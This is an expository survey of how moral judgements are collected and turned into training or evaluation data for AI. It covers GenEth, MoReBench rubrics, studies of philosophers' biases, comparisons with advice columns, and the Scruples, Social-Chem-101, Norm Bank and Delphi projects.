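Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, believed that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. But they thought ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas, especially about how machines should treat people, and that a program could generalise from these cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents such a program. McLaren had let the engineers' cases define a principle because nobody could write a usable definition, whereas the Andersons wanted an explicit definition because no list of cases could cover all of a machine's possible actions.

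In GenEth's main example, a car can take control from its driver. Each option gets a score on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicists judged that the car should leave the driver in control. In Case 2, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and they judged that the car should take control.

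| | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver alone (right) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: take control (wrong) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2: take control (right) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver alone (wrong) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The program works only with the differences. It begins with a rule that approves every option, right or wrong, and tightens the rule until it approves only the right ones. Let $\Delta$ stand for how much better an option does on a duty than the alternative. After Case 1, the rule approves any option with $\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1$. This fails in Case 2, where the right option has −2 on autonomy, so the program adds a second way to qualify:

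$$(\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge -1 \;\land\; \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1) \;\lor\; \Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge 1.$$

In words, an option is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, or if it is at most slightly worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. This rule gives the right answer in both cases. Anderson and Anderson chose the technique, called *inductive logic programming*, partly because it needs few examples and produces a rule that people can read.

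The full example has six cases and two more duties, to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm. An action can qualify under the final rule in five ways, and better lane-keeping is still enough on its own. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer back. Taking control qualifies because it keeps the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone also qualifies because it prevents harm. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against a life, so the program had no way to learn which matters more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule, but somebody has to think of the missing case first. The gap can be seen by reading the rule, whereas it would be much harder to find in a language model fine-tuned on the same verdicts.

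To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered driving, medication reminders, search and rescue, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. But 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 85% of the time. They disagreed most about the patient's treatment, which Anderson and Anderson consider too sensitive to leave to a machine.

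Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would rise if the questions brought out the ethically relevant features more clearly. It probably would, but that shows that people do much of the work before the program starts. Somebody has to notice the child, decide that the child matters and turn the danger into a number. GenEth would receive the case of the nurse who discovers a colleague's overdose as a few integers for patient safety and loyalty, which would leave even less to work out than a MoralChoice scenario does.

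*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the related systems MedEthEx, which gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medicine. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports a later GenEth principle with eight features, including honouring commitments and preventing immobility. The system can explain a choice by showing how the options compared on each feature.

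### How philosophers wrote the rubrics of MoReBench

*MoReBench*, by Chiu and colleagues, has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 rubric criteria, the work of 53 experts in moral philosophy. About two-thirds of the experts had a doctorate in philosophy or law, and the others had professional experience. Of all the experts, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so the rubrics reflect a fairly narrow part of the world.

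Philosophers did not write most of the scenarios. Some come from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday problems, and others from AIRiskDilemmas, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The rest are based on published ethics cases, including some written for student debates. An AI model expanded many of the scenarios, following instructions to make the choice harder. It also rewrote the published cases as dilemmas with two options. The finished scenarios average 195 words, more than five times the length of an ambiguous MoralChoice scenario. In 59% of them a person wants advice, and in the others an AI has to act.

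For each scenario, an expert drafted a rubric like the nurse's. Each criterion tests a single point and has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert revised the rubric, and the research team reviewed it. About 39% of the criteria concern whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, and 24% concern whether it weighs them logically. Only 8% concern illegal or harmful advice.

The experts were told to stay neutral between moral theories, and reviewers had to remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. A dilemma with no agreed answer can therefore still have a marking scheme, which MoralChoice's 680 ambiguous scenarios lacked. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance, though a test with only 30 cases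 could miss a small bias.

*MoReBench* doesn't show how far two philosophers working separately would list the same considerations, because the second expert started from the first one's draft. It does report that two experts' agreement on whether an answer met a criterion was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure measures only how consistently experts applied the marking scheme.

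A separate set of 150 scenarios has rubrics written from within a single theory, with 30 scenarios for each:

| Theory | The question it asks about an action |
|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could I consistently want everyone to act on this principle? |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Does it produce the most good overall, counting everyone equally? |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? |
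| Scanlonian contractualism | Could anyone reasonably reject a principle that allows it? |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Would self-interested people bargain their way to a rule that allows it? |

The models tested in 2025 did best on Kantian deontology (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse on virtue ethics (58.0%) and contractarianism (56.7%). MoralReason rewarded its utilitarian model for using words from a list. The philosophers' rubrics could improve on this by checking whether the answer counted everyone's welfare.

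### Marking one answer

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to continue to the summit. Success would bring medical data that might help treat oxygen shortage, and years of funding depend on it. But Alex, the most reliable climber, is slightly confused and slow to react, which may be signs of early altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend, thinks they can go on.

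The rubric has 20 criteria, 18 for things to include and two for things to avoid. An answer earns the weight of every good point it makes and every fault it avoids:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{weights of points made} + \text{weights of faults avoided}}{\text{all weights, ignoring minus signs}}.$$

The weights here add up to 51. Suppose a model answers: "You have to weigh valuable research against Alex's safety. Alex is your strongest climber, so if the altitude is affecting Alex, the others may be next. A rescue up there would be nearly impossible, so turn back." A fairly generous judge might mark it like this:

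| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Weighs the research against Alex's safety (three criteria) | 9 |
| Identifies Alex as the strongest climber | 2 |
| Sees Alex's symptoms as a warning for the others | 3 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 3 |
| Explains how the reasoning supports it | 3 |
| Does not call one option universally correct | 3 |
| Does not suggest leaving Alex behind with Maya | 3 |
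| **Total** | **26 of 51** |

The score is 51. The answer loses points for leaving out the grant money, the researchers' reputations, the possible medical treatment and Maya's opinion, among other things. A guide who just said "turn back now" would earn at most 9 points, a score of 18, although that may be the best advice for someone on the mountain with minutes to decide. The rubric rewards a full analysis, which isn't always what the person asking needs. It also counts some things more than once. Three criteria all give 3 points for weighing research against safety, despite the instruction that criteria should not overlap.

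An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, does the marking. It scored 76.3 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy against human experts' decisions, while GPT-5, the best judge tested, scored 77.5. The trial cost $1.91 with GPT-oss-120b and $156.12 with GPT-5, so the choice is understandable. Even so, a judge at this level makes a fair number of mistakes, which would carry over into any model trained on its marks.

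### From marking scheme to reward

Such rubrics could be used directly in the reinforcement learning method of Gunjal and colleagues, with each answer's score as its reward. The fuller answer would earn 51 and "turn back now" 18, while a refusal to answer would still earn 12 because it commits neither fault. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on these rubrics. A developer could try it with 500 of the scenarios, since Chiu and colleagues planned to keep the other 500 private as a test.

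A model trained on the raw score would learn to mention everything, including details such as the grant money, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. Several of the smaller models outscored larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote out more of their reasoning.

*MoReBench* also reports a length-corrected score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its answers in characters. This works tolerably for comparing models, but it would be a very poor reward for single answers because it favours very short ones. The answer "Turn back now" has 13 characters, so its corrected score would be over 1,300. A simple limit on length would be safer.

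### When models write the marking scheme

On the original test, models from 2025 met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on logical weighing. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue that such results underrate the models. The philosophers were asked to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models were asked to write an answer and lost points for whatever it left out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the same task as the philosophers.

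For 100 of the scenarios, each model wrote its own rubric. GPT-oss-120b then checked whether the point of each human criterion appeared anywhere in that model's rubric.

| Model | Human content found in the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
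| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The last four are small, old models, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Another explanation is that the judge accepted loose matches, or that any list of 20 sensible points will cover most of another. A second comparison in the same paper gives some support to these alternatives. It turned the criteria into embeddings, merged near-duplicates, and found that 46.5% of the human points had no close match among the models' points. Embeddings can fail to match two wordings of the same idea, as Zhu and Lazar warn, so the true overlap probably lies between the two results.

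They also counted the points that only one side raised, including a point only if the embeddings and GPT-5.4 agreed on which side it belonged to. Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, the models had 5,748 unique points and the philosophers 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. A typical model had about five per scenario and the philosopher two or three. Zhu and Lazar picked the scenarios in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio would probably be higher in a random sample.

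The ratio is less impressive for two reasons. First, GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio (4.44), wrote about 36 criteria per scenario in another sample, compared with the philosophers' 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the philosophers, and its ratio was 1.63. Second, many of the models' extra points are about how to present an answer. The largest group, with 2,559 points against the philosophers' 542, is "practical wisdom or framing", which includes connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. Without that group, the overall ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

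The examples show what philosophers and models each tend to miss. In one scenario, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a beloved band after allegations against its singer. The philosopher noted that someone else might write the article anyway, and that the other band members may be blameless. The model's output lacked both points but included two that the philosopher missed, a warning that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could be a source of bias and a suggestion to consult an editor.

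#### Did the philosophers break their own rules?

Under the instructions for *MoReBench*, a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced each proposal. The two models changed 5,043 criteria (44%), and the average score for the same answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

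One original criterion, about a patient reluctant to take medication, required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new criterion is whether the answer addresses the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. The original looks too narrow, since a good answer could easily leave out the therapist's difficulties.

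But a broader criterion is easier for any answer to meet, so higher scores were almost guaranteed. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that small models can organise moral considerations well, but it could equally mean that the test no longer separates good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately weak, middling and strong answers to 30 scenarios, and the original rubrics distinguished them. An easy check would be to score those answers again under the new wording. If the weak ones, written in the manner of an average middle-school pupil, also scored in the high 80s, the rewrite would have removed the rubrics' ability to distinguish weak answers from strong ones. Zhu and Lazar do not report running this check.

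The figure of 44% also depends on which AI judge does the checking. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample. All three agreed that 24% of the human-written criteria and 6% of the AI-written ones were too narrow. The philosophers did worse than the models according to all three judges, but they had been told to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case". A specific criterion is more likely to suit only one line of argument, and the check measured only generality.

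AI models made all the judgements about whether two criteria matched, whether a point was unique, whether a criterion was too narrow and whether an answer met it. GPT-5.4 made three of these four kinds of judgement and was also one of the models being compared. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that one model favours its own style, but all of them may still prefer the general, balanced sentences that AI models tend to write. It would help a lot if a few philosophers repeated a sample of the judgements without knowing who wrote each criterion.

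#### What is left for the experts

The results favour having a model draft a developer's checklist of considerations and a philosopher correct it, which is close to what Zhu and Lazar recommend. This would cost less than commissioning 23,000 criteria, and the philosopher could add the two or three points per scenario that the model missed. Gunjal and colleagues' medical results suggest some caution, because AI-written rubrics worked as well as human ones only when the AI could consult a reference answer.

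A useful rubric also needs sensible weights as well as good coverage. Someone has to decide that leaving Alex behind scores −3 and forgetting the grant money only −2. The share of human content found in a model's rubric does not show whether the model would weigh these points sensibly. Zhu and Lazar add that rubrics don't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

They also say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad without human answers to compare. *MoReBench* allows a small comparison because it has expert-written answers for 30 scenarios. The strong ones averaged 0.53 to 0.55, but the scale is unclear. The text describes scores from 0 to 100, while the printed formula runs from −1 to 1, so 0.53 could mean 53% or about 77% of the available points. On either reading, philosophers' answers of about 500 words fell well short of full marks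 on other philosophers' rubrics, so the models' 60% to 75% looks much less like failure.

### How steady are philosophers' own verdicts?

GenEth is based on the assumption that an ethicist's verdict depends on the facts of the case, but experiments suggest that it can also depend on which case came before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical scenarios influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

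In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the usual trolley problem, in which flipping a switch kills one person instead of five, and a version in which saving the five requires pushing someone into the vehicle's path or dropping them through a trapdoor.

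Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions the same rating when they saw the switch first, and 56% did so when they saw it second. This shift looks larger than other philosophers' (42% to 52%), but the comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that specialising in ethics made philosophers' ratings less dependent on the order.

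Wording mattered even more. Participants imagined a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. When the options gave the number of people who would "die", 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options gave the number who would "be saved". Among other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The effects were no smaller for the half of participants who had to wait 15 seconds and were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case, or for those who were familiar with the problems or already had a stable opinion on them.

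In the 2012 study, the order of the scenarios also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the follow-up, order made no detectable difference (59% endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other). Philosophers' general principles may therefore be more stable than their verdicts on cases, though other results in the follow-up were mixed.

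Defenders of moral expertise had expected philosophical training to protect against such biases, an argument known as the *expertise defence*. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, points out that this is easy to test and that later studies have confirmed the order effects. Tobia et al. studied a different bias, in which people judge an action differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it. Philosophers showed this bias about as strongly as other people, but in the opposite direction. This could matter for *MoReBench*, where some dilemmas are about "I" and others about "you".

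Another defence is that the wording effect isn't a bias. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to prefer the certain option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have the same effect every time, but the effect weakened when participants had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. They say their results surprised them, and they still doubt that the philosophers best known for work on the trolley problem would change their minds depending on the order of the cases.

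A more promising defence is that philosophers are more skilled at handling arguments than at reaching verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence. A philosopher who gives a wrong verdict may never find out, so it would not be surprising if practice improved the arguments more than the verdicts. On that view, *MoReBench* makes better use of philosophers than GenEth does, because it asks them what an argument should contain. Some later projects go further and ask experts only which factors matter.

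The experiments also used puzzles that are known to divide people. Reordering the questions would probably change few ethicists' minds about a clear case, such as whether a car should let its driver drift between lanes. For harder cases, a developer can shuffle the questions for each judge, ask some of them twice in different words, and set aside the verdicts that change.

### The columnist and the chatbot

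Researchers can also compare an expert's advice with a model's by asking readers which they prefer. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4o answer them too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the model's answers as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In another part of the study, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

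Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recommends skepticism about such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. The ratings show that readers found the advice convincing, but not that it was right. Readers might like Appiah's answer to a hard question less because it tells them something unwelcome.

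Style is another possible explanation. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to a similar study that compared GPT-4 with undergraduates, attributes the model's advantage to its language. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to use. If style explains much of the preference, a developer who used readers' ratings as a reward would mostly be training the model to sound wise.

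Experts may prefer AI advice less strongly than the public does, but the evidence is weak. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), which also compared GPT-4 with Appiah, online participants chose the model's advice 60% of the time. A panel of clergy and academics in ethics and decision-making chose it 61 times out of 110, or 55%, which is not significantly different from an even split. But with only 110 choices, the result could easily have fallen short of significance even if the experts' preference was as strong as the public's.

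## Verdicts from the public: Reddit, advice columns and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Philosophers' judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Members of the public supply far more judgements, some as paid crowdworkers and others on a Reddit forum, where they post verdicts for free in a format that a program can count. The largest collection in this section, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has about 1.7 million judgements. Researchers used it to train Delphi, the 2021 model that answers moral questions with short verdicts such as "it's rude".

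### How a forum vote becomes data

Posters on the forum r/AmItheAsshole describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote by commenting with one of five standard abbreviations. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) turned the votes on posts from November 2018 to April 2019 into a large dataset.

| Vote | Meaning | How Scruples records it | Share of votes |
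|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | More information needed | 2.1% |

(The shares come from a sample of 2,500 posts.)

In one post, the author sees a salesperson in an insurance company's uniform at the door, says "Sorry, not interested" and closes it before the salesperson can speak. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven voters chose NTA, so Scruples records that the salesperson was in the wrong. The voters may not have meant that, because someone writing a quick comment can easily ignore the difference between NTA, which clears only the author, and NAH, which also clears the other person. A model trained on this record could learn that it is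 wrong for a salesperson to knock on someone's door.

The researchers' program took posts and comments from an archive of Reddit, filtered out unusable ones and searched the rest for the abbreviations. It counted only direct replies to the post, to keep the votes relevant and more independent. Authors sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, and these edits could give away the verdict, so the program used the original text, which a forum bot preserves. Lourie and colleagues checked 625 posts and 625 comments by hand and found that the filter was nearly always right and that the program was a little less reliable at identifying the votes.

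Scruples has 32,766 posts and 626,714 votes, but some posts have thousands of votes while the median post has eight. If a community is split exactly in half, eight random voters will divide 6–2 or more lopsidedly about 29% of the time, so many of the apparent majorities could be due to chance.

### Keeping the disagreement

Lourie and colleagues therefore trained models to predict how the votes would divide, instead of only the winning verdict. An ordinary model gives each verdict a single probability, and a probability of 50% is ambiguous. The model may be confident that people will split evenly, or it may expect them all to agree without knowing on what. To separate the two, the researchers had the model produce a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict $j$. The predicted share of the votes is

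$$\hat p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}.$$

With two verdicts, the values (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split on average, but every split is equally likely under (1, 1), while under (50, 50) the split is probably close to even.

On unseen posts, the best model's prediction error was 1.030. Assigning equal chances to all five verdicts would give an error of 1.609. The estimated best possible error was 0.742, which is above zero because even someone who knew the community's views perfectly couldn't predict which few members would comment. Most of the model's improvement did not come from the $\alpha$ values, because a version trained directly on the vote shares did equally well on the development data. Both did only slightly better than a version trained on the majority verdict.

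Scruples also has 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the posts' titles. Paid workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.783 on these pairs and people scored 0.804. On the full stories, the model scored 0.302 and people scored 0.490. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the model's main difficulty was following a complicated story. Current models are much better at this than models were in 2020.

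### Rules of thumb from Reddit and Dear Abby

Social-Chem-101, another collection from 2020, contains general rules instead of votes. According to Clausen and colleagues, its scenarios come from Reddit, the archive of the American advice column Dear Abby, and a set of short everyday stories by crowdworkers. Other crowdworkers wrote several *rules of thumb* for each scenario. A rule of thumb combines an action with a judgement, as in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".

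In the case of the nurse whose colleague gave a patient a double dose, a worker might write "You should tell a doctor when a patient gets the wrong dose" and "It's good to stand by your colleagues". Most people would accept both rules, but the rules don't settle which should take priority when they conflict. The engineers' ethics board explained why danger to the public outweighed loyalty to an employer. A list of rules of thumb includes the considerations but not the reasons for ranking one above another.

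Social-Chem-101 takes only scenarios from an advice column and gets its judgements from crowdworkers. This keeps the data closer to ordinary opinion and prevents one columnist from dominating it. It also discards the columnist's replies, along with any verdict and rationale they contain, even though the columnist has long experience of such problems. Newspapers also select the letters, printing the ones they expect readers to enjoy.

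### What is in the Commonsense Norm Bank

The Norm Bank combines existing datasets in a single question-and-answer format. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, list four sources:

| Source | Judgements | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | 1.5 million | Actions and judgements from the rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Crowdworkers' short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action |
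| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, with judgements of whether they are offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, clear-cut scenarios |

Moral Stories is built on Social-Chem-101, and together they supply about 97% of the Norm Bank. Many of the situations come from Reddit, but the verdicts do not include the forum's votes. An early version of Delphi could also compare two actions, which it learned to do from the pairs in Scruples, but its makers later removed this function from the public website.

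Many of the 1.7 million judgements are variations that software produced from the originals, not separate human decisions. For example, the software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", so that the model could learn to agree with the first statement and reject the second. It also turned statements into questions, combined actions with their circumstances, and varied the punctuation and capitals. People had only sorted the items in ETHICS and Social Bias Frames into categories, so the researchers wrote a list of phrases and sampled each verdict's wording from it.

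Some of the judgements are not about morality. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "it's bad". In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object that this is a matter of health, and that a Mormon drinking coffee is a matter of religious rules. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between convention and morality. Even without a sharp line, a model that calls both a stomach ache and a betrayal "bad" gives its user little idea of why either is bad.

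### Delphi's accuracy and its public trial

Delphi is based on an 11-billion-parameter Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions. Its strength is adjusting its verdicts when a few added words change a situation. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi's accuracy on 1,000 unseen examples from the Norm Bank by asking three crowdworkers whether each answer was plausible. A majority judged 92.8% of the answers plausible. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, and GPT-4 later scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching.

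The gap probably exaggerates how much moral teaching Delphi received. Much of GPT-3's trouble was with the kind of answer the test required, since its score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. In another experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples, compared with 93.2% when the remaining million and a half or so were included. To score that well after so few examples, the model must already have been able to do most of what the test requires.

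The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors soon asked it questions that no crowdworker had thought of. The Carnegie Council reports that Delphi gave approving answers about spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents, but labelled spending $15 billion wasteful. Users could also easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocide answers. Nautilus noted that Delphi labelled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers acknowledged that Delphi did poorly on illegal acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry never should.

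Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything. By the time a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* appeared, the public had sent over four million queries. These were a much harder test than the 1,000 examples, because the examples came from the same sources as the training data, while people who want to embarrass a model look for situations its training missed.

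The researchers then used visitors' questions to improve Delphi. They selected 78,131 queries, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. They trained a new model, Delphi+, on the corrected answers as well as the Norm Bank.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong and Delphi+ 0.7%. The original Delphi's error rate was highest, at 6.07%, on statements about social class. Adding the word "should" to the statements reduced its overall error rate to 0.2%, perhaps because it had treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world.

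A second remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules:

1. The program breaks a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways, and has Delphi judge each version.
2. It applies ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, the philosopher whose work also underlies MoralChoice.
3. It marks the judgements that conflict, such as opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same act.
4. It looks for the most consistent overall set of judgements and takes the final verdict from that.

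For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the phrase "achieve a greater good" as positive and "mass genocide" as negative. "Mass genocide" was also negative under the rule against killing, and the final verdict was negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on hostile questions from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets a user see which part of a situation led to the verdict.

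### From what people say to what is right

Talat and colleagues think better data cannot solve Delphi's basic problem. They compare Delphi to a contest, described in a 1907 article, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had one weight, which anyone could check with a scale. They argue that moral questions are not like this, so an average of moral opinions measures only those opinions.

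Their main example is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model could predict that majority's judgements perfectly and still be wrong about how to treat Roma. Majorities also change their minds, as they did about slavery, because some people argue with the accepted view. Talat and colleagues call a model that turns existing opinions into norms "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority but nobody can debate with it or vote it out. No one is clearly responsible for its verdicts either, because each one combines the judgements of many workers who never saw the question.

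The argument holds even if moral facts exist and people are trying to estimate them. Averaging helps only if people make different mistakes, and a prejudice is a mistake that many people share. If everyone at the fair had been told that oxen weigh half what they do, the average guess would have been far too low.

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi only predicts the judgements of a group of Americans, and that releasing the Norm Bank doesn't mean endorsing what is in it. They trained Delphi on examples partly because general rules are hard to apply to real situations, and to limit the influence of researchers' own values. They agree that crowd opinion isn't enough. They base the project on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases, and argued 20 years later that principles of justice must also correct those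 judgements. They describe Delphi as the first half of that process and say it isn't ready to be an authority on how to live.

The reply would be convincing if Delphi's answers were phrased as predictions, such as "most of our crowdworkers would call this rude". That would have been an easy change. Scruples, which predicts how a community's votes will divide, is an example of a descriptive model.

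Jiang and colleagues also went beyond description in their tests. In the human-rights test, they counted every disagreement with the Declaration as an error. If Delphi were purely descriptive, a disagreement would be an error only if the crowdworkers accepted the right that Delphi's answer rejected. The researchers also used Delphi to choose kinder sentences for computer-written stories, and other groups have used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. These uses are sensible, but they treat the crowd's verdict as a guide to what should happen.

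Talat and colleagues make the stronger argument on this point, though their conclusion that such models are unsafe "at any accuracy" is too strong. Experts share prejudices too. The engineers' ethics board, for example, spent years defending a ban on competitive bidding that mainly benefited engineers. The crowd's verdict is also decent evidence on everyday matters, such as whether a remark would hurt someone. Delphi+ and the hybrid are attempts to correct the majority, as the objection requires, although someone still has to choose and defend the corrections.

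Talat and colleagues would prefer to build safety into machines directly, just as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. That approach works for many products but helps less with a chatbot whose user asks whether to report a colleague, because nearly any useful answer will favour some course of action.

### One family of datasets

Clausen and colleagues traced which datasets reuse material from which, and found that most go back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101, which all rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers. If a developer who distrusts the Norm Bank tests a model on several other collections and the results agree, the agreement may partly reflect these shared sources.

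Moral Stories builds on the rules of thumb in Social-Chem-101. Other researchers then used a language model to create conflicting versions of those stories, and another group adapted Moral Stories into French as HistoiresMorales. Adaptation can change a story's names and places, but the rule behind it still comes from an American crowdworker. Each step produces a dataset with a new name and a new paper, which makes problems in the original harder to see.

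Clausen and colleagues say that the "vast majority" of datasets derive from the three, but their table puts only 27 of the 45 in the related group, including the three themselves, and lists the other 18 as independent. A dataset counts as independent if it doesn't reuse another one, so the 18 include UniMoral, which also takes material from r/AmItheAsshole.

These datasets share sources, which makes it hard to build a fair held-out test. The Norm Bank contains much of Moral Stories in another form, so a high score on Moral Stories would be little evidence that a model trained on the Norm Bank can judge new cases. When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on ETHICS, they pointed out that its short commonsense scenarios had been in the training data. As with the engineers' opinions, a fair split would have to keep each original post or story together with everything derived from it.

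### Who posts, who votes and who is missing

Young men are over-represented on Reddit as a whole, but r/AmItheAsshole may differ. The Norm Bank's judges were mostly educated, white Americans. As an example of the result, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Delphi's coverage of other cultures is patchy, since it correctly labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam.

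The posts also cover a limited part of life. The most common topics in Scruples are family, friends and romantic partners, with some disputes at work or in shops. These cases usefully complement the engineers' opinions, which rarely mention families, but they contain little about professional duties.

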